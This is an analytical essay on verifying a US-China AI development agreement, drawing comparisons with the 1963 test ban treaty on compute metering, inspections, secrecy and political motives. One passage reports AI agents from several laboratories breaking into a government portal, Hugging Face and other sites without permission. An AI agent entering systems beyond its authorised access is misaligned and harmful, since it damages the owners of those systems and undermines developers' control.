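Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter gives inspectors some evidence of how much computation a machine has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how far this evidence can limit hidden work on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. A perfect meter on its own could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared type of arithmetic. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) That ceiling is deliberately cautious, but a more realistic test still allowed at least 41%. The ceiling fell to 5.9% under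 the tightest extra conditions, which include letting inspectors repeat the declared work at the same settings.

A declared cluster of 100,000 chips, each running at 10^15 operations a second, could perform at most 8.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Even 5.9% of that is about 5 × 10^25, so inspectors with the best version of this method could rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^25. The calculation assumes that newer chips behave like the A100, which nobody has shown. The result agrees with the view of Baker and colleagues that sensors outside the chips suit only agreements that can tolerate a margin of error.

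#### Re-running samples

Sensors and taps provide little evidence of whether the declared work is genuine. To test that, inspectors rerun random segments of a declared training run on computers they control, starting each from the model's saved state, and compare the results with the declared ones. An operator who claimed to have trained a harmless model while doing something else would have to forge intermediate results that pass this test. Researchers have found ways to do so, so inspectors would need further tests to detect forgeries. Honest runs on different machines may also give slightly different results.

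Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the most advanced practical work. It was written after AI company leaders asked the American government in July 2026 to support verification tools. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that reruns declared work and taps the network on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A second company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment, and publishes failures as well as successes. This is the firms' own account and includes no results. One rack also holds far fewer chips than the 33,000 in the example, or the more than 100,000 in the cluster that Cankaya and colleagues design for.

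### People who know

Large training runs need many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in company publications and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (not including Microsoft staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Any of these workers, listed or not, might report a breach, and trying to hide a site from satellites would involve more contractors who could also report it.

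A treaty could give staff a confidential way to read what their employer had declared, regular meetings in person with inspectors, and a financial reward for a true report. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for contradictions. Intelligence services would keep recruiting sources regardless of the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence rather than its own work.

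Governments could start using most of these methods at short notice, and they are the only group that needs no new equipment. Nobody knows how well they would work. An employee who reports a company for breaking the law expects some protection from the state, but the state itself may have ordered a treaty breach. It could also restrict the project to a small group of vetted people under surveillance. That becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering, so whistleblowing would become less effective as AI systems became more powerful. Baker and colleagues expect some human involvement to remain, at least among managers and maintenance staff.

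### How does this compare with the seismic problem?

Small events that resemble ordinary ones are hard for both a test-ban network and an AI inspectorate to detect. The network designed at Geneva became unreliable below about 5 kilotons, and satellite detection of data centres becomes unreliable below about 10 MW. A treaty can respond by allowing whatever is too small to verify, as the American proposal of 1960 did for underground tests. This works less well for AI because training methods keep improving. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 46 MW to train now would take only 4.6 MW in about two years.

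A state that tested bombs in secret ran a new risk of detection with each explosion, but a state hiding a data centre does not run a new risk with each satellite pass. If the first search missed the data centre because it looked like a warehouse, the tenth will probably miss it for the same reason. The risk from employees does accumulate, since each of them has another chance to talk every month.

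False alarms would also take a different form, because earthquakes gave seismologists new suspicious events every year, whereas data centres stay in place. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit all of them once and then keep them under observation. However, the estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and many other buildings use that much power, so inspectors could not treat every such building as suspicious.

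Inside a declared data centre, false alarms would come from errors in the records. If faulty equipment or careless staff caused errors in one of every thousand records at an honest operator, the 3,200 random checks that catch a cheat 96% of the time would also find a mismatch there 96% of the time. The parties would have to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate, and a cheat could try to stay within that limit. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear findings in stages, from a request for clarification to a temporary pause of the cluster.

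AI inspectors have one advantage in timing, because they may be able to detect a breach before it is complete. A seismometer records an explosion within minutes, but only after the breach has happened. Satellites can photograph a large data centre during construction, and a 100-day training run leaves time to intervene. Once the run ends, though, the model exists and its owner can copy it. The Megaspeed investigation had lasted more than 22 months by November 2026, long enough for six consecutive 100-day runs.

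The last difference is what counts as proof. Nuclear inspectors could prove a violation by drilling into a test site and bringing up radioactive rock. In a hidden AI cluster, inspectors would find only chips, and the operators might have erased every record of what they did. A treaty can avoid having to prove that a training run took place by counting an undeclared cluster, or a refusal to cooperate, as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors already presume a violation when a state refuses them access.

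### Undetectable, or countable?

Pessimists argue that a government could break an AI agreement without anyone noticing, so only honest governments would give anything up. Asked in 2025 about a pause in dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. Optimists reply that AI needs chips, which very few factories can make and which inspectors can count.

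The two claims are partly about different things, buildings and chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) accept much of the pessimists' case about buildings. Developers can increasingly spread a training run across several sites, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt every year, so the sites get smaller. They write that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with", and therefore recommend tracking chips instead of data centres.

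Whether the optimists are right about chips depends largely on the chips already sold. If around a million of these remain untraced, a state that controls even a few per cent of them can carry out the run in the example, and inspecting new production will not prevent it. The pessimists are therefore right about a treaty signed tomorrow, unless its members first carry out a much better census than Epoch AI could make from public sources. A government that owns the chips could supply that census quickly, and the other side's intelligence services could check it against what they know. A census that left only a few thousand chips unexplained would be strong evidence for the optimists, while one that left hundreds of thousands would support the pessimists.

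Seismologists could learn from the underground tests that continued after 1963, but AI inspectors have no known treaty breach to study. Almost everything written about technical methods is analysis of what an attacker might do, and the few experiments cover a single type of chip or one rack. Further evidence has to come from staged breaches, in which one team runs undeclared work in a declared data centre and another tries to find it. Baker and colleagues want such contests, if possible with intelligence agencies taking part, before manufacturers produce any equipment in quantity. In 2025 they could identify only $4.1 million in grants for one of the main proposals, with between $2 million and $10 million more on the way for related hardware.

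## What would each side have to reveal to be checked?

To show that it was keeping an AI agreement, a government would have to let its rival learn something about the work inside its data centres. The same access could expose its companies' models and training methods, their customers' data, and computing done for the armed forces. Engineers are trying to build checks that reveal the answer to one agreed question and nothing else. So far they have run these checks only on a small scale, between organisations that wanted them to succeed.

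### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money if both cut their armed forces, yet they seldom agree to. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors who search a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting foreign inspectors look wherever they liked.

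They model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. A deal between the two has to meet two conditions:

- The transparency requirement: the watching state must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay.
- The security requirement: what the watching state learns must not help it so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal.

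In a closed deal, the watching state relies on its own spies, satellites and sensors, whereas in an open deal the other state cooperates, for example by admitting inspectors.

If we leave out the model's discount on future gains, cheating does not pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by having a deal, G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. If G is 100, S is 20, k is 2 and λ is 10%, the watching state needs at least a 33% chance of detecting the effort. Raising λ alone to 20% raises that minimum to 88%, so weapons that a state can build quickly require much closer monitoring.

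The security requirement limits that monitoring. An open deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman show that without this limit, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up further.

Activities that are small, quick or easily mistaken for civilian work need more intrusive inspection. States will accept less inspection when they keep other secrets in the same places, which Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets. They compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material, which takes a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which a state could do at many military bases. Checking the second ban would reveal far more about the country's defences.

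Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sensitive sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both concealed weapons work and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. The case shows that a government with nothing banned to hide may still refuse inspection. It gives weaker support to the general claim that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare, since states also refuse limits because they want the weapons. In 1963 the American Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing in every environment, whatever the Soviets might reveal.

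### Inspectors on Soviet soil

In these terms, the 1963 treaty was a closed deal. American stations and aircraft could detect Soviet atmospheric tests from outside the country, so Moscow revealed nothing by signing. A ban on underground tests would have required an open deal, and the two sides never agreed on a number of inspections.

The Soviets feared espionage partly because it could expose their missile sites. In July 1962 the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, reported that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, though Thompson did not think this was his only reason. American officials thought the fear had some basis. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman cite a secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to which access to Soviet territory might provide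 targets for an attack on Soviet forces. Inspectors would also have had to search a whole district, because the control network could not locate an event precisely.

Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July 1963 but still agreed to black boxes, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. These sealed seismometers record ground movement and can't be used to look for missiles. His acceptance of them while refusing inspections fits Coe and Vaynman's argument better than it fits a general dislike of foreign monitoring.

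The 1963 paper also mentions a Soviet objection unrelated to espionage. Soviet leaders did not want any authority on their territory that they did not control and that was meant to limit what they could do. Limiting what inspectors learned would not have met this objection. But these are American interpretations, as few records of internal Soviet discussions are available.

Coe and Vaynman report that during the Cold War the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself. It had less reason to worry about its own secrets because it expected the Soviets to refuse.

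### What could an inspector of a data centre learn?

An AI agreement covering training runs would need each side to agree to some disclosure, because outside observers can find a large data centre but cannot see what it computes. Baker and colleagues want any check to protect models, data and code above all, but an inspector might learn other things.

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Whose secret it is |
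|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the parameters) | Run the model itself | The developer's |
| Training methods and code | Train equally good models with less compute | The developer's |
| Customers' data | Learn about people and businesses | The customers' |
| Military and intelligence work | Learn what the government uses AI for | The government's |
| Chip numbers, bottlenecks and breakdowns | Estimate how fast the country could expand its computing in a crisis | Shared by companies and government |

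Stolen weights would be a worse loss than most military secrets. Learning a missile's location helps an attacker without giving him the missile, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the model and could use it or train it further.

Private firms own much of what is in the table. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier where civilian firms with no security role run the sites. AI companies fit this description only partly, because one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Coe and Vaynman's model also treats each state as a single actor weighing its own losses and gains. A government would decide whether to sign an AI agreement, but a company would bear much of the loss if its methods reached a competitor. Firms would therefore have reasons to oppose inspections that their government thought worthwhile.

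The two countries also have different things to protect. Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their models, so they would lose less than American companies if inspectors copied model weights. But a country with fewer advanced chips might not want to show how few it has. Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars for a similar reason. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level" and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know.

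Inspectors also have information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both an AI system's developer and its testers. A developer that saw the test questions in advance could train its model to pass them. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may also contain dangerous knowledge.

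### Daley's three warnings

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks that these difficulties make one another worse. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws three warnings from the history of arms control:

- Evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work, which also show how a company organises its most valuable process.
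- Better monitoring can mean better spying. Software that can find a forbidden run in a data centre's records may also work out how often the company runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A rival could store the records and analyse them again with better software.
- Governments decide how much verification is enough. Instruments have measurable limits, but no measurement can settle how much remaining risk to accept. Daley's example is the cavity theory of 1959. The effect was real, but opponents of a test ban could assume the conditions most favourable to a cheat and call any remaining risk unacceptable.

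He argues that these form a loop. A government that fears spying restricts what it will show, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. A technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement less likely.

The negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s are a good test of this claim. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. From 1980 to 1983 the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused, believing that the Americans would use them to study its other weapons. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. Critics called the plan "Fruit Loops", because it would have let the Soviets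 inspect the factory that made the breakfast cereal. Up to this point, events fit Daley's loop well, because the demand for more certainty had made both sides more afraid of spying.

The negotiators of the 1987 INF Treaty reached agreement by accepting less thorough checks. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's closed container. The Americans accepted that the Soviets could still hide some violations.

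A change in Soviet thinking also helped. Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide disorder in the armed forces, and by April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing very intrusive inspections. The scanner did not end the suspicion, since the Soviets later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. Still, the better instrument had helped to solve one problem without worsening the other, so Daley's loop is a risk but not inevitable. Avoiding it depends on whether engineers can separate the evidence of compliance from other information.

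Daley calls this quality "filterability" and says nobody has shown that monitoring of AI data centres can have it against a hostile state. The missile case was easier in one respect, because inspectors could measure a single number with a scanner at the gate. The size of a training run is also a single number, but inspectors have to work it out from records of what the chips did.

### Could a computer do the checking?

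The reply to Daley is that a checking program can reveal less than a human inspector. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that human inspectors notice and remember things outside their task. Both governments could read the program line by line and confirm that it outputs only the agreed result. The inspected side would then run it on its private data, and cryptography would prove to the other side that the right program had run on the right data.

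The two sides would still have to limit the questions an inspector may ask. If he could ask whether a training run was larger than any size he chose, twenty yes-or-no answers, each halving the remaining range, would identify the run's size among about a million possibilities. An agreement would have to fix the threshold in advance and restrict how often an inspector could ask.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried such a check in 2024 with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

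1. Each side put its own material on its own server, with a made-up version that the other side could see.
2. A researcher wrote the test program using only the made-up versions.
3. Both sides read the program and approved it.
4. The real material went, encrypted, to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. This one used an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.
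5. The program ran, the researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down.

None of the material was secret. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's tests. The process took 28 minutes. Computation took just over one minute, and the participants spent the rest writing the test and agreeing on it. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which a company would normally want to hide.

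OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the 2024 pilot protected no real secrets, but that one in 2026 did. AVERI, an organisation that evaluates AI, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the test ran in Google's own cloud, so the testers relied on the enclave to keep their questions from Google.

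Harack writes that the 2024 pilot's approach could work at scale today. Trask and colleagues were more cautious, listing large clusters as future work partly because the timing of messages between chips might leak information about a model. Harack's claim is about commercial oversight. Like Baker and colleagues, he doubts that today's chip security would withstand a determined state.

Even a perfect enclave would give a treaty inspector only part of the information they need. In both pilots, testers examined a model that its owner had volunteered. An inspector would also need to know how much compute went into training it and whether the owner had another model elsewhere. For the training record, Harack suggests fingerprints much like those in Cankaya and colleagues' design, with the later checks done in a neutral data centre that both governments oversee. He expects a complete system to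 take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

Beijing would also have reason to doubt the existing equipment, because Chinese inspectors would be relying on American companies to prove that other American companies were keeping the agreement. Nvidia and Microsoft supplied the hardware and the cloud in 2024, and their services certified that the enclave was genuine.

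## Did governments in 1963 have reasons to sign that are missing for AI?

Governments in 1963 had several reasons to sign that are missing for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could end a practice that was contaminating their own populations without losing much military strength, because both already had large arsenals. In late 2026, Washington fears that a lead in AI could decide its rivalry with Beijing, private companies sell what a treaty would limit, and AI accidents have so far done little harm that ordinary people notice. But one motive could be stronger for AI than for nuclear testing, because an AI system that nobody controls would endanger both countries at once.

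Kennedy explained the treaty in a televised address on 26 July 1963, the day after the negotiators initialled it. He gave four reasons to support it: it could ease tension with the Soviet Union, reduce the danger from fallout, slow the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and leave the United States safer than unlimited testing would. He was trying to win over the Senate, so these were the reasons he expected to persuade senators. Khrushchev's motives are harder to establish because historians have fewer Soviet records.

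### Fallout that people could measure

The BRAVO test at Bikini in March 1954 released 15,000 kilotons, two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. The crew of 23 fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Inspectors in Japanese ports found radioactive tuna. Within about 18 months more than 30 million Japanese, a third of the population, had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

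Scientists could trace fallout into people's bodies. Fallout contains strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and then into children's bones and teeth. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis, Missouri, collected baby teeth and compared them by year of birth. Their first results, published in November 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in children born during the early 1950s. That same month, tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day strike against nuclear weapons and testing.

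The average dose from fallout was small, but billions of people received it. The United Nations committee on radiation later estimated that it peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts a year, about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated in 1958 that every 1,000 kilotons exploded in the air would eventually claim about 10,000 victims, on the disputed assumption that even the smallest dose does some harm. Even in the late 1990s, the US National Cancer Institute could only estimate that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests alone would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers among Americans. Kennedy acted without a precise count, telling his audience that the number of sick children might seem small to some people, but "it is not a statistical issue".

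Public anger does not explain the date of the treaty. Protests were already widespread in 1958, yet the nuclear powers resumed atmospheric testing in 1961 and carried out about 178 tests of all kinds in 1962, more than in any other year. Fallout better explains which tests the governments gave up. Eisenhower's 1959 offer and Kennedy's 1961 offer both covered atmospheric tests, which caused the fallout, though cheating was also easiest to detect in the atmosphere.

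### Have the AI incidents of 2026 taken the place of fallout?

The nearest equivalents are cases in which AI agents entered computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal in June and broke into Hugging Face in July, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* adds several US government websites to the list. Other laboratories then reported similar cases. The incidents had some effect. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed government sites. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents.

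In a September 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs* (available in Russian as Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*), the nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche say they think the AI incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are unlikely to create the lasting pressure that a system of oversight would need. They acknowledge that the disclosures alarmed Washington, but argue that the incidents are still ambiguous, are remote from most people's lives, and have not caused large-scale damage.

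The record of 1963 supports them on remoteness, but less on the scale of the damage. Fallout had killed few identifiable people, but parents worried about it because it was in the milk and laboratories could measure how much. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for the danger from AI agents. The number of break-ins is a poor substitute because it depends on which companies look for them and publish what they find.

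Fallout also came from every atmospheric explosion, even those that went to plan, so the only way to end it was to stop exploding bombs in the air. The break-ins, by contrast, were failures of control, so a developer can respond by promising stronger barriers around its test systems and continue training. A government that wants to avoid a treaty can accept that promise.

Americans do have one complaint about AI that, like fallout, is local and measurable. State lawmakers are proposing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In Pennsylvania, developers seeking state permits must make binding commitments on energy costs and environmental protection. Companies could relieve this pressure by paying for their own power stations or building elsewhere.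 Similarly, when nuclear tests moved underground after 1963, most of the fallout stopped and the public lost much of its interest, but the weapons kept improving.

### Fear after Cuba

The Cuban Missile Crisis gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement. Panda and LaRoche list some ways it could have ended in nuclear war. American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear force there. A Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against American ships. When an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters that went to protect it carried nuclear weapons.

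On 28 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis ended, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that they should give priority to the problem of nuclear proliferation and to a test ban. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. But the fear caused by the crisis took time to lead to a treaty. The two sides were still haggling over two, three or eight inspections after the crisis, and Khrushchev accepted a limited ban only nine months after it ended. A test ban would not have prevented the crisis, because the warheads in Cuba were already built. The treaty appealed to the two governments partly because it was a quick way to show that they could agree.

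In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had themselves managed a crisis that threatened both their countries, and had seen it slipping out of their control. No American or Chinese leader has yet had to manage an AI emergency in which both countries faced disaster. Such an emergency could occur without a catastrophe. Very few people died in the Cuban crisis, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not lead the Soviet Union and the United States to agree on the Baruch Plan a year later.

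### What the two sides had to give up

Both governments signed with large arsenals, and neither could expect a few more tests in the air to decide the Cold War. In 1963 the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The Soviets had just finished their 1961 and 1962 test series, which included a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded. Both countries could keep developing warheads through underground tests. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would prolong the American lead, because the Soviets had less experience with underground testing, which was harder and more expensive.

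American leaders talk about AI as if a lead would decide everything. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter". The Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Kluth thinks Trump sees no reason to slow down because he believes the United States is narrowly ahead, and Beijing sees no way to slow down without losing while it is slightly behind.

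The belief that a lead in AI would be permanent is unproven, but it is enough to obstruct a treaty because it makes cheating seem more dangerous. A secret Soviet test would have given Moscow a somewhat better warhead. If a secret training run could give one country lasting superiority, its rival would want near certainty of detecting the run, which no current verification method offers.

The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence research institute in Virginia, goes further, claiming that China wants AI arms control because it is behind in the most advanced models and intends to cheat while American firms obey the law (NIPP, 2026). It compares China to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The claim about intentions is hard to test, and McNamara's testimony is evidence against the institute's view of who gains, since a country that is ahead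 can also want a freeze. The Soviet preparations for new tests during the moratorium are better evidence for the institute's suspicion, though they broke no treaty.

### Private companies and what they sell

Governments owned the bombs they agreed not to test in the air, and the American weapons laboratories kept their work and budgets because testing continued underground. No company sold nuclear explosions, so none lost a product.

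AI companies earn their money from the models that a training limit would restrict, and they decide when to release them to the public. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* likens the power that the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have over releases to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In its account, a release might also harm millions of people, though the harm would come later and through people who misused the model. Nothing in the nuclear field resembles selling a powerful general-purpose system to the public. Governments could still order companies to stop, and Washington already restricts chip exports, but they would have to overcome an industry with customers and investors in most of the economy.

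In 1963 the best-known opponents of a test ban included bomb designers such as Teller, and the presidents had to overcome their opposition. In September 2026, by contrast, an AI developer asked for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which the news agency ANI summarised in three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

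A company loses much less by admitting evaluators than by postponing a model, and neither man promised to slow down alone. Their statements still show that commercial interest need not block an agreement. A company that fears losing its market to a rival can accept a rule that also binds the rival, and only governments can extend such a rule to companies in another country.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports a similar warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on 22 November. Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, used Wang's essay to call for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

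According to the notes for LaRoche and Panda's podcast conversation, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. The test ban gives this some support, because in 1963 each government already controlled its own weapons programme and could carry out what it signed. But the lack of foreign rules can also delay domestic ones, since an American company will resist a limit more strongly if its Chinese competitors face none.

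### Slowing other countries

Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. A test ban would make it harder for a new nuclear state to prove that its weapon design worked. China worried Kennedy most, and he told Harriman to find out in Moscow whether Khrushchev would act to limit the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, but he had his own quarrel with Beijing. In 1959 the Soviet Union had refused to deliver a promised sample bomb to China, citing the test-ban talks in Geneva as a reason. While Harriman was in Moscow in July 1963, Soviet and Chinese delegations were also meeting there and failed to repair their alliance.

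France and China did not sign the treaty. The Chinese government called it a "big fraud" and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. India signed, then tested underground in 1974, which the treaty allowed. The treaty did little to slow other states, but in 1963 the hope of slowing them gave the two main rivals a common interest.

Washington and Beijing share some fears about third parties in AI. Veja mentions cyberattacks on essential infrastructure and the use of AI to develop biological weapons, threats that could come from terrorists or smaller states as well as from either power. But the main American effort to slow another country's AI is aimed at China. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times'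 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Washington is therefore trying to slow the country whose signature it would need, whereas in 1963 it wanted Moscow's help against a third country's programme.

### What Washington and Beijing said that autumn

Both governments spoke about the risks of AI between September and November 2026, but in the statements below neither proposed slowing it.

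- 25 September: After the Washington summit, the White House announced the US-China AI dialogue, which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
- 28 September: Beijing described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).
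- 10 November: Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, but wanted "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
- 19 November: Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.
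- The same week: Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his word for AI. He called it "almost completely good" but said "we have to be careful".

Xi's wording is warmer towards cooperation, but it commits China to very little, because a developer can claim to keep AI under human control while training ever larger models. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase that covers trade and many other issues.

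Trump's position is closer to a refusal, though it leaves room for exchanging information and perhaps for rules that do not slow American companies. The US government was further along in the summer of 1958, when Eisenhower offered to suspend tests before anyone had negotiated a treaty.

### Does the comparison flatter the nuclear record?

Panda and LaRoche argue that people who want to copy the nuclear order credit it with successes that had other causes. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, combined with security guarantees and access to markets. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland gave up because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb because they were determined to and could withstand the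 pressure. France and China, two of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, joined it only in 1992.

They add that 81 years without nuclear war owe a good deal to luck, and that the comparison hides differences that make AI harder to govern. Nuclear material is easier to trace, states control the weapons, and nuclear technology has fairly limited uses. AI comes from private companies that move faster than regulators, and it is spreading through almost every part of the economy. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian report on the essay, adds that a model can also be copied, transferred and adapted.

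Most of the proposals that Panda and LaRoche discuss are larger than a test ban. One, from Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind, would let only well-regulated states own powerful chips. Others would create an inspection agency like the IAEA or rely on mutual vulnerability between the United States and China. The 1963 treaty had no inspectors and did not claim to stop proliferation, so some of the essay's criticism does not apply to it. Luck also had little to do with the drop in fallout after 1963. The essay's argument about motives does apply, and is more damaging. Panda and LaRoche say that AI has had no moment like the bombings of 1945, when fear turned into political action, and that the world cannot safely wait for one.

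### Could fear of losing control supply the missing motive?

Supporters of an agreement can answer that the two governments already share a fear, because a system that nobody could control would harm both countries, whichever one built it. Kluth describes the choice using two games from the theory of conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would do better if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves.

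The difference depends on where the danger comes from. The numbers in the table below are illustrative, and higher is better for a government. The second column leaves out loss of control. In the third, even one country racing endangers both and lowers each one's number by 3. In the fourth, the danger arises only when both race, because each then cuts corners to keep up.

| Choices | No shared danger | Danger if either races | Danger only if both race |
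|---|---|---|---|
| Both limit AI | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, the other limits | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −3 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −2 each | −2 each |

With no shared danger, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It gives a payoff of 5 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Kluth notes that players who meet repeatedly can still reach a stable result, as the nuclear powers did. With these payoffs, breaking a deal gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so keeping it is worthwhile if there is always at least an even chance of another round. A lead that settles the contest for good removes the later rounds, so believing in such a lead badly undermines the reason to keep a deal.

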